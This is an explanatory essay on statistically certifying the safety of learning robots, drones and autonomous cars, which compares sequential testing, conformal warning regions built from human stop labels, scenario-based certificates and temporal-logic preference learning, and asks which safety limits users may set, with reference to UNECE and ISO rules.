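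For the delivery robot, the owner bets against the claim that it fails on at least 26% of its trips. A $1 ticket could pay $1.35 after a clean trip and nothing after a failure. If the robot fails exactly 26% of the time, the average payout is 0.74 × $1.35, or about $1. The owner can put all the money from one trip into tickets for the next, so the payouts multiply. After ten clean trips, $1 has grown to just over $20.

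This reproduces the ordinary ten-trip test and shows the problem with letting the owner start a new batch after each failure. The first failure loses all the money, so every new batch needs another dollar. An owner prepared to try 20 batches has to set aside $20, and turning $1 into $20 in one batch only recovers that money. To finish with 20 times the total stake, a single batch has to turn $1 into $400, which takes 20 clean trips. Dividing the 5% among the rounds gave the same answer.

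The owner can avoid losing everything by betting more cautiously. For example, the ticket could pay $1.22 after a clean trip and $0.38 after a failure. It still pays at most $1 on average if the robot fails on at least 26% of trips. With no failures, the money reaches $20 after 16 trips, and the owner needs about five more clean trips for each failure. If the robot really fails on 10% of its trips, the owner needs about 40 trips on average, compared with about 70 when waiting for 20 clean trips in a row.

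The owner can check the total after every trip and stop whenever they like, because if the robot fails on at least 26% of trips, the chance that the money *ever* reaches $20 is at most 5%. Grünwald and colleagues compare this to a casino, where no rule for reinvesting or deciding when to go home lets a player expect to win.

This flexibility usually makes real effects harder to detect. In an example from *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026), an ordinary fixed-sample test detected a real effect 90% of the time, but an e-value method detected it only 44% of the time. Holmes and Walker say that such methods often need nearly twice as much data to match the ordinary test. A safe robot may therefore wait much longer for approval.

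Holmes and Walker propose a more efficient method for studies with a planned maximum size. At each check, they assume the claim being tested is true and calculate the chance that the planned final test would still reject it. They stop once this chance is high enough. In the same example, their method detected the effect 91% of the time with a maximum of 510 observations, the same limit they gave the e-value method. Their method is the better choice if the designer can commit to a maximum. But the comparison somewhat disadvantages e-values, because their main advantage is that the designer can keep collecting data past any planned limit.

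Both methods are valid only if the robot stays the same throughout the test. If a correction changes the robot after trip 12, the money won on the first 12 trips is evidence about the old version. Reaching $20 later would show only that at least one version fails on less than 26% of trips, and that might not be the version the owner keeps. The designer has to start a new bet after every update and count the stake for each one.

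### Learning where a person would press stop

A clean-run test treats a stop as bad news. Feldman and colleagues instead use stop labels as the data for a warning system. Their drone keeps its original controller, and the system learns to give a warning in situations where a person would stop the flight. In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

1. A person watches flights and stops any that become unsafe. For each of the N stopped flights, the program stores the drone's state at that moment, including its position, angle and speed.
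2. For each stored state, the program measures the distance to the nearest other stored state. It sorts these N distances from smallest to largest and picks the one in position k, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. The designer chooses ε, the share of unsafe flights that the system may miss.
3. The program draws a ball with this distance as its radius around each stored state. The drone gives a warning whenever it enters one of the balls.

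The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the ranks of past errors to put a limit on future ones. Suppose N = 25 and ε = 0.2, so that k = 21. If the next stop comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, it is just another member of a group of 26, and its distance is equally likely to have any rank in that group. The chance that it has one of the 21 lowest ranks is 21/26, or 81%. Feldman and colleagues prove that this reasoning still works when the program calculates the radius from the stored states alone, and so

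P(the next unsafe state is inside the warning region) ≥ 1 − ε

The theorem doesn't depend on how common different kinds of unsafe state are, or on how the program measures distance. But k can't be larger than N, so ε must be at least 1/(N + 1). With 25 stops the designer can't promise a miss rate below 3.8%, and promising 1% takes 99 stops. If the original controller is already good, a person may have to watch thousands of flights to collect that many.

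Since an unsafe flight ends at the first unsafe state, the same limit applies to whole flights: the system misses at most a share ε of the unsafe ones. If the original controller makes a flight unsafe with probability β, then

P(unsafe flight without a warning) ≤ εβ

Feldman and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone whose controller didn't know about four obstacles. The drone crashed in 52% of the flights they used to build the warning system. With ε = 0.2, the theorem limits unwarned crashes to 0.2 × 52%, or 10.4%, of flights. None of the 50 test flights with the warning system ended in a collision.

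The 52% is an estimate. The theorem's limit is an average over all the sets of stops the designer might have collected, so an unlucky set of 25 could produce a system that misses more than 20% of unsafe flights. In a closely related method, the share of unsafe states that the region catches would typically vary by about eight percentage points from one set of 25 to another.

The theorem also doesn't limit false alarms. A system that warned on every flight would never miss a danger, but nobody would keep it switched on. Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by also measuring how close the drone is to states from safe flights. This changes the shape of the warning region but keeps the limit on misses.

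The designer has to decide when to stop collecting labels without looking at how the warning region is turning out, for example by continuing until there are 25 stops. Continuing until the region looks small enough would be another form of repeated checking, because the 25 stored states would no longer be a fair sample.

### "Unsafe" means what the labeller would stop

In the obstacle test, the simulator ended a flight when the drone collided, so the bound applies to collisions. In the other tests, a person decided when to stop. In one, a drone had to fly through a gate, and one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed unlikely to make it. The researchers built the system 20 times from different subsets of these flights, and on average it missed no more of the remaining stopped flights than ε allowed.

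This is good evidence that the method can reproduce one person's judgement, but the theorem holds whether or not that judgement is right. If the labeller never notices how close the drone comes to a hanging cable, the program stores no states near the cable. The system can then stay silent there and still meet its guarantee exactly.

Labellers may also disagree. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate region for each person and checking what share of the other person's stops it contains. If both regions contain about the expected share, the designer can combine the data. If not, the drone can keep both regions and give a warning when it enters either one. Keeping both regions satisfies both people, though probably with more false alarms, but it doesn't help with a danger that both overlooked.

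The guarantee weakens as the drone's errors become less like those in the data. Feldman and colleagues measure the change by the total variation distance d, which is 0 if the old and new errors follow the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. The system then catches at least

1 − ε − (2d − d²) × N/(N + 1)

of the new unsafe states. With 25 stops and ε = 0.05, even a modest shift of d = 0.1 lowers the guaranteed share from 95% to 77%.

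The actual loss depends on what changed. In one experiment, the drone could start in either half of a room, and each half had its own obstacles. When the researchers collected data from only one half, the miss rate rose sharply as more flights began in the other. When at least a quarter of the data came from each half, the miss rate stayed near 5% even when the mix of starting points changed.

### After the controller changes

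A designer will probably want the drone to avoid the warning region as well as announce it. Forbidding the drone from entering is the obvious way to do this, but it undermines the guarantee. The region contains most of the places where the old controller had trouble. If the new controller never goes there, every remaining crash happens outside the region, without a warning.

Feldman and colleagues compared this approach with three others, using ε = 0.1 and 50 simulated flights for each:

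| Controller | Flights that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Switches to a backup controller after a warning | 14% |
| Strictly avoids the warning region | 32% |
| Avoids the region but may enter at a cost | 30% |
| Minimises a learned estimate of risk | 50% |

Both avoidance methods prevented many collisions, but the remaining collisions clustered near the corners of obstacles. The backup controller did best. It takes over when the drone's planned path enters the warning region, then steers towards the path of an earlier safe flight. The original controller flies the drone until the first warning, so until then the drone behaves as it did when the researchers collected the data.

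The theorem still limits how often the drone gets into trouble before any warning. It doesn't cover what happens afterwards, because the backup controller can crash too. When the backup controller hands control back, the drone may also be in a state it rarely reached in the original flights.

Feldman and colleagues therefore call εβ a heuristic for the changed controller, based on the assumption that most crashes come from missed warnings. Here it would predict collisions in 5.2% of flights, well below the 14% in the table. Over 20 repetitions with new data, the collision rate roughly matched the heuristic's prediction. The heuristic is thus useful for choosing ε, but a designer who needs a guarantee for the changed drone still has to test the drone.

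They also tried the backup controller on a real drone. One of the researchers had watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for example because the drone flew too low over a table or through a ladder. In 30 real flights with the backup controller, the drone avoided some of this behaviour, but it sometimes entered states that the system rated as unsafe, which hadn't happened in simulation. The researchers suggest this was because the real drone didn't move exactly as their model predicted.

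The same difficulty affects any robot that learns over many feedback rounds. Stops from the first round reflect the errors of the first version, and every useful correction makes them less relevant. The designer needs new stops from the final version, which will be harder to collect if the corrections have worked.

### Counting the data that a design has used

The methods so far need fresh runs after the last change. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a way to use the same data for design and certification. It starts with N recorded scenarios, such as 500 combinations of furniture, people and delivery addresses. The designer also needs a program that can produce a controller from any list of scenarios, and a property that each run either has or lacks, such as "no collision". The method then works as follows:

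1. Start with an initial controller and an empty list.
2. Run the controller on all the scenarios that aren't on the list. If every run has the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the scenario with the worst violation to the list, build a new controller from the list, and return to step 2.

When the loop ends, the controller depends only on the k scenarios on the list. It has also passed all the others, so they work somewhat like a test set. They aren't quite a fair test, because the loop continued until they all passed, but the certificate corrects for this.

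To calculate it, let X be the number of failures in N independent runs of a system with failure probability p. The upper bound is the value of p, above k/N, at which

P(X = k) = δ × P(X > k) / (Np)

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. This is a rearrangement of the formula that Paccagnan and colleagues use. In effect, every scenario that the design used counts against it, much as a failure would.

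With 500 scenarios, 95% confidence and ten scenarios on the list, the bound is 4.3%. Ten failures in 500 completely fresh runs would give a slightly lower bound, about 3.4%, but would require collecting a separate test set. If the controller needed 50 scenarios on the list instead of ten, the bound would rise to 14%.

The basic method stops only when no violations remain, which could take a long time or produce an overcautious robot. An extended version lets the designer choose another stopping condition, such as a maximum number of updates. In the certificate, k then includes both the scenarios used and any violations among the unused ones. A controller that used eight scenarios and fails on two of the others therefore gets the same bound as one that used ten and passes the rest.

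The designer can also choose the stopping point afterwards. The method can produce at most 500 controllers from 500 scenarios, one for each length of the list. If the designer divides the 5% chance of error among them, all 500 bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, so anyone can pick a controller for any reason and still rely on its bound.

| Scenarios used plus remaining violations | Bound if the designer sets the stopping rule in advance | Bound if someone chooses the stopping point afterwards |
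|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 14% | 17% |

A satisfied user can stop the process at any point and still have a guarantee, but the bound rises from 4.3% to 6.3%. The user's satisfaction only determines which controller is chosen. Somebody still has to check that controller on every unused scenario, because the bound depends on how many violations remain.

### Could the user's verdict be the property?

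Paccagnan and colleagues let the designer choose any property that depends only on the controller and the scenario. "The user would call this run safe" would qualify only if several conditions held.

The user's standard would have to stay fixed, so that the same run always gets the same verdict. If the user becomes more tolerant after a quiet week, the later checks test a different property from the earlier ones. Replaying old runs can reveal such a shift but can't rule it out.

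The user would also have to judge every run. With 500 scenarios and ten updates, the basic method needs 5,445 verdicts, because each new controller has to be tested on all the unused scenarios again. If the user didn't watch a run, the lack of a complaint can't count as a verdict.

The extended version can reduce this work. During the design stage, a sensor could rank the scenarios, for instance by how close the robot came to a person. The user would then judge only the final controller's runs on the unused scenarios. If the controller used ten scenarios, the user would still have to judge 490 runs, but could do so from short clips over several days.

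If the user also corrects the robot, those corrections must depend only on the scenarios on the list. Suppose the user watches the robot in all 500 scenarios and then gives general advice, such as "keep away from doors". That advice carries information from scenarios that the certificate counts as unused, so the bound no longer holds.

The scenarios would have to be independent samples of the conditions in which the robot will work, and the designer must be able to replay each one with every new controller. This is easy for a gust of wind but hard for a child's behavior, because a recording shows only how the child reacted to the robot with its old controller. A simulator would have to predict the child's reaction to the new one.

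If all these conditions held, the certificate would put an upper limit on how often this user would call a new run unsafe. Suppose that limit is 4.3%, and the user can't see a toddler behind the sofa. The robot could hit the toddler on a run that the user calls safe, and that run would count towards the 95.7% of runs called safe.

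## Which safety limits should be taken out of the user's hands?

A user who can't see a toddler behind the sofa shouldn't set the rule that protects the toddler. Engineers or lawmakers could fix the safety constraints in advance and let the user choose only among behaviours that meet them. For example, the user could decide how early a car brakes for a stop sign, but the car would always have to stop.

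If user feedback can't change the safety limits, wrong feedback does much less harm. When the program gets the user's preferences wrong, the user gets a ride they dislike rather than a dangerous one. This holds only if the limits cover the real dangers and the machine can stay within those limits.

### A stop sign in temporal logic

Karagulle and colleagues write traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities such as speed and position change over time. Every drive gets a score, which is positive if the drive obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. The score follows from the wording of the rule:

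- An inequality scores its margin. If the car must stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian and is 5 metres away, the score is 3.
- "And" takes the lowest score among its parts, because all of them have to hold.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over time, for the same reason.
- "Eventually" takes the highest score over time, because one good moment is enough.

The weighted version multiplies the scores for each part of the rule and each moment in time by positive weights before taking the lowest or highest score. A program learns these weights from the user's comparisons.

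In simplified form, the stop-sign rule requires the car to eventually stop before the line. An ordinary score doesn't work for "speed equals zero", because even a perfect stop scores exactly 0. The researchers therefore use a signal that is infinity when the car is stationary and minus infinity when it is moving. At each moment, the score is the lower of this signal and the distance left to the line.

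This hypothetical example compares three drives under two sets of weights. The second set weights the sixth second at 0.2 and the ninth at 1, which suits someone who likes to stop late.

| Drive | Score with equal weights | Score with late-stop weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in second 6, 2 m before the line | 2 | 0.4 |
| Stops in second 9, 0.5 m before the line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rolls through without stopping | −∞ | −∞ |

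The weights reverse the order of the two lawful drives, but they can't make the rolling stop outscore either one. The weights are positive, so multiplying a score by one never changes its sign. The lowest or highest of several weighted scores also has the same sign as the lowest or highest of the unweighted ones. A drive that breaks the rule therefore scores below zero whatever the weights are. If the user says they prefer the rolling stop, no weights can fit that answer, and the program fits as many of the user's other answers as it can.

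The delivery robot was steered past obstacles by a weighted sum, which can let a high score on one requirement make up for a low score on another. In temporal logic, a comfortable ride can't make up for a violation, because joining requirements with "and" takes the lowest score instead of adding the scores.

But the proof doesn't cover choices between two violations. If every available action breaks some rule, all the scores are negative and the weights determine which action ranks as least bad. A small weight on the distance to the pedestrian could then make a near miss rank as less serious than slight speeding. The participants compared only lawful drives, so they were never asked to choose between violations.

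### What the ordinary programs chose

The traffic rules didn't make the method worse at learning preferences. On new pairs of lawful drives, it predicted people's answers about as well as two ordinary preference-learning programs did in the stop-sign scenario, and slightly better than they did in the pedestrian-crossing scenario.

Using one participant's answers, the researchers then made the programs choose between a lawful drive and one that broke the stop-sign rule. The table shows how often each program chose the lawful drive.

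| Training data | With the traffic rule | Bradley–Terry model | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs of lawful drives | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| The same, plus 50 pairs with one unlawful drive | 100% | 87% | 100% |

After training on lawful drives alone, both ordinary programs did worse than chance. The formula guarantees the 100% in the first column, so that figure isn't really an experimental result. The other programs' failures are more informative, although they are based on one person's preferences and simulated violations. Adding unlawful drives helped a lot but didn't guarantee the right choice on every new pair, and realistic violations can be hard to produce.

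*Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, a follow-up by Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, cut the number of questions from 50 to at most 12. Professional racing drivers recorded 17 lawful drives in each of two scenarios, and eleven participants compared these drives in a driving simulator. The program chose each question for its expected information gain and stopped early if its confidence in one set of weights reached 99%.

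The learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used for learning and 79% of the answers to three further questions. Agreement on the further questions was 86% where the program had reached 99% confidence, and works out to about half in the other four cases. These are decent results for less than 20 minutes of a person's time, and an error affects only which lawful drive the person gets.

### Better weights don't repair a missing rule

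Those programs relied mainly on randomly sampled weights, so they could miss the best ones. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* presents a way to find the weights that agree with the most answers. The search is hard because weights multiply each other through the layers of a formula. Logarithms turn these products into sums, which standard optimisation software handles much better:

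log(weight × score) = log(weight) + log(score)

Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, but even a lawful drive has parts with negative scores, such as every moment before the car stops. Those parts can't determine the drive's final score under any weights, so the program removes them first. For an unlawful drive, it removes the positive parts and uses the absolute values of the negative ones.

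In one test, a simulated robot had to visit either of two regions and then a third, without entering a forbidden square. The program learned from five comparisons, and reversing one of them changed the robot's path.

The other test did not involve safety, but it shows how much depends on the person who writes the formula. The researchers described a good Formula 1 race with five rules, learned the weights from three earlier races at Monza, and predicted the order of the 2025 race. Including cars that failed to finish, the program put 85% of pairs of cars in the right order, compared with an average of 79% for random sampling. When they left out the rule about lap times, the fit to the earlier races improved from 85% to 90%, but accuracy on the 2025 race fell to 65%.

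A good fit to past answers therefore didn't reveal that a rule was missing. The same could happen with a traffic formula that omits cyclists if none of the training drives includes one. The "optimal" weights are those that match as many of the user's answers as possible, which doesn't make them the safest. The software may also fail to find them if it reaches its time limit, which was four hours in the Formula 1 test.

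Fixed rules can also constrain a robot that learns by imitation. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) describes an underwater robot that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish while avoiding coral. The robot learns from demonstrations of earlier missions, and the program enforces the safety rule throughout the learning instead of filtering the result afterwards. The demonstrators' habits can influence the order of the visits but can't override the rule to avoid coral.

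### When the user's words shape the limit

Some newer systems are less clear about what the user may change. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, let a driver give instructions in ordinary language, such as a request for a more aggressive ride. A language model translates them into settings for the controller. The controller then keeps track of P, the probability that the car will stay within its lane limits for a fixed time ahead, and accepts only actions that satisfy

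expected rate of change of P ≥ −a(P − 0.9)

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. This resembles the control barrier function of the walking robot, except that it limits a probability instead of a distance. If the car starts with P above 0.9 and the model of its motion is right, the researchers prove that P stays at or above 0.9 on average.

The controller also handled false information from the user. In simulations on icy roads, the user insisted that the road was dry, so the car started with a friction estimate of 0.82 to 0.90. Measurements then lowered the estimate to about 0.35, within the true range of 0.3 to 0.4. Across all the tests with user instructions, the car stayed within its limits in 94 to 100% of runs.

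That is a good way to treat a factual mistake, because the car can measure friction better than the user can. But the user's words also influence the lane limits, and the framework lets the user choose the acceptable risk. A car could score 99% because it drove well or because somebody had asked for wider limits. To take this decision away from the user, a designer would have to fix the widest permitted limits and the lowest permitted probability outside the language model.

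Experts may need to move their own limits, though. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, consider brachytherapy, in which doctors treat a tumour with a radiation source placed inside the body. A soft bound is a target and a hard bound is a limit that the plan must not cross:

| Quantity | Soft bound | Hard bound |
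|---|---|---|
| Share of the tumour that gets enough radiation | Above 95% | Above 90% |
| Dose to the bladder, in centigrays | Below 513 | Below 601 |

In each round, the program shows the doctor a few treatment plans and the doctor moves one bound. For example, if every plan with 95% coverage brings the bladder close to 601, the doctor might accept less coverage. The program also looks just outside the stated bounds for better plans that the doctor may have overlooked.

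The doctor can move the hard bounds as well as the soft ones, and the program treats each stated hard bound as a noisy measurement of the one the doctor wants. Letting the user move hard bounds makes sense when the user is a trained clinician who is responsible for the patient and understands what a higher dose does. It would work poorly for the owner of a delivery robot, who might raise the limit on contact force just because the robot keeps stopping.

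### A fixed weight doesn't fix the risk

In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) let passengers influence how much weight the car's planner gives to speed, smoothness and motion sickness, but collision risk always makes up half of the total weight. A separate safety supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds of every plan and looks for a safer command if the car would leave the road or come too close to another vehicle.

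The researchers tested three simulated passengers, with low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness. None of the 2,304 learning drives or 1,188 evaluation drives ended in a collision, and the passengers' average emotion score improved in seven of the nine scenarios. But only 36 of the evaluation drives used the final weights, so the formula for clean runs gives an upper bound of about 8% on the final controllers' collision rate per one-minute drive. The researchers say the result is not a formal guarantee.

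The table shows what happened with the final weights when the passengers were highly susceptible to motion sickness.

| Passenger | What they care about | Average shortest time to collision | Steps on which the supervisor intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Speed only | 1.6 s | 4.3% |
| Bob | Speed, smoothness and sickness | 3.8 s | 0.6% |
| Zoey | Speed, unless she feels sick | 3.3 s | 1.8% |

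The weight on collision risk was the same for every passenger, but their preferences still affected how dangerously the car drove. Alice's car got much closer to a collision than Bob's because her preference for speed changed what the car gained by taking a risk, though not the penalty for it. In a variant that ignored smoothness, the car had one collision in 2,304 learning drives.

The system also exceeded its own motion limits on 106 of roughly 840,000 steps. The supervisor caused 16 of these, and the other 90 occurred when the planner failed to find a solution and the car used a simple backup command. The highest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2 m/s². That would be very unpleasant for a passenger, and it is also a safety problem because it is more than ordinary tyres can usually provide. The simulation doesn't model tyres losing their grip, so a real car might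 have skidded. As Mo and colleagues acknowledge, the backup command and the supervisor need to obey the same limits as the planner.

### Whose tolerance counts?

People who share a robot may disagree about how much danger is acceptable. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* considers users who agree on what is costly but have different limits on the total cost. The paper defines the shared safety threshold as the most permissive user's limit, above which everyone objects to the robot's behaviour.

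Suppose three neighbours share a pavement delivery robot. One would accept at most 1 close pass (coming within 50 cm of someone) per trip, another 3, and the third 10. The shared threshold is then 10. A trip with eight close passes stays below it, although two of the three neighbours would reject it.

Now add a pedestrian whom nobody asked, and who wouldn't accept any close passes.

| Way to combine the limits | Three neighbours | With the pedestrian |
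|---|---|---|
| Highest limit | 10 | 10 |
| Median limit | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest limit | 1 | 0 |

Asking the pedestrian wouldn't have helped under the paper's definition, because a stricter person never changes the highest limit. One reckless newcomer, however, can raise it for everybody. The definition is a bad way to decide what the robot may do to people, though it is reasonable as a description of what the whole crowd agrees on.

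Using the lowest limit anyone chooses protects the pedestrian but lets one person shut down the service, since a robot that may never pass anyone closely can't use a narrow pavement. The median is a compromise between people who benefit from the robot and people who gain nothing from it and may be hurt, but if more customers were added, they would soon outvote the pedestrian.

A better approach is to ask who would be harmed. One neighbour may accept ten close passes to their own feet, but that doesn't permit the robot to pass the pedestrian as closely. The robot could apply each neighbour's limit only when it is near that neighbour, and use a limit set by experts or the law near everyone else. By this standard, users should set a limit only if they bear the risk and can judge it. A healthy adult owner can often decide how close the robot comes to them, but not how close it comes to a child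 or a stranger.

Limits on a total have another weakness when a robot combines behaviours that different users approved. The crowd paper gives an example with two steps and a total cost limit of 1. One behaviour has a cost of 1 at the first step and none at the second, and the other has the reverse. Each is acceptable alone, but a robot that switches between them can incur a cost of 2. Switching only between whole trips avoids this but makes the robot less flexible. A rule that forbids an action at every moment doesn't have this problem, because no combination of behaviours that obey the rule can break it.

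The researchers used simulated users and also tested the effect of getting some of the preference labels wrong. As the share of wrong labels increased, safety got worse but the robots' task performance hardly changed, so customers who noticed only whether their parcels arrived would have had no reason to complain.

### What regulators ask for

Designers can rely on the law for clear rules in some situations, such as at stop signs, but it gives no simple number for the overall risk. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted global rules for driverless vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written about the draft, describes this as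 a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The draft didn't prescribe a single performance threshold.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the proposed global regulation required of manufacturers:

- a system for managing safety within the company
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case showing that the vehicle can safely perform the entire driving task
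- monitoring and reporting after the vehicle enters service

UN News (2026) reports that the adopted rules require audits of the safety management system, which must cover the driving system's whole life, and that simulators and other test environments must meet strict standards of credibility. At a UNECE session in March, a co-chair of the working group said the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs).

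User satisfaction isn't among these requirements, though the draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs does cover interactions between the driving system and its users. A car whose passengers don't understand when they have to take over could be dangerous however well it drives. But finding out whether people can use a car safely is different from accepting their approval as evidence that it is safe. A manufacturer that put passenger ratings in its safety case would still have to explain how those ratings demonstrate a low risk.

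The rules also need national action to take full effect. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its vehicle safety standards in the coming years.

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. It is based on risk assessment and protective measures. For robots that may touch workers, it also draws on force and pressure limits that ISO first published in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. The pressure limits came largely from tests in which volunteers signalled when increasing pressure began to hurt. Researchers collected these reactions from a group under controlled conditions, and the limits don't rise when one worker says the robot's grip feels fine.

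### Letting users tighten the limits

Fixed rules can miss things that a user notices. An engineer may not know that the robot frightens the dog, or that the owner has just had shoulder surgery and can't move aside quickly. Zoey also needed a constraint of her own, because her emotion score collapses once her motion sickness passes a certain level. The car instead traded her sickness off against speed, and in one of four final test drives with high susceptibility, it went past her limit for almost eight seconds.

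A natural answer is to let users tighten the limits but not loosen them. If experts require 30 cm of clearance, the owner can raise it to 50 cm but can't lower it to 10 cm. This extends Prabhakar and Billard's idea of combining a personal filter with a standard one. A user can add a rule about the dog without weakening any other rule.

Overcautious users are the hardest case for this arrangement. The trials with the four-legged robot showed that people can feel endangered by a machine with good safeguards. Suppose an owner wrongly objects to one safe pass in 50, and each complaint adds 5 cm to the required clearance. At that rate, 500 passes raise the clearance from 30 cm to 80 cm. Correct approvals can't lower it again, so these errors add up. In a corridor with at most 60 cm free between the robot and a person, the robot can no longer get past.

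The designer can prevent this by letting users withdraw their own restrictions at any time. "Tighten only" should protect the experts' 30 cm, not the extra 50 cm that the owner added by mistake. Before a restriction takes effect, the robot could also tell the owner what it would no longer do, such as deliver to the bedroom when somebody is in the corridor.

Extra caution can be dangerous too. A delivery robot that waits in a corridor is usually just a nuisance, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. If a passenger demands a larger gap than the traffic allows, the car might be unable to satisfy both the request and the experts' rules. The request then has to give way first, and the car should tell the passenger that it couldn't keep to it. An annoyed user may also switch the whole system off. Karagulle and colleagues argue that personalisation makes this less likely, though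 their studies didn't measure it.

Some people, however, need a looser limit. A wheelchair user with little arm movement may need the robot to bring a cup within 10 cm, which the 30 cm rule forbids. Experts could approve a separate handover mode, in which the robot may come closer if it moves very slowly and limits its force. The user could turn this mode on but could not create a riskier one.

If many users complain that a limit is too strict, the manufacturer has good reason to investigate it. The manufacturer can test a smaller clearance, including on people who react slowly and on bystanders who never agreed to use the robot, and change the limit if the results support doing so. Until then, the robot should keep its 30 cm clearance, no matter how satisfied its owner would be with 10 cm.
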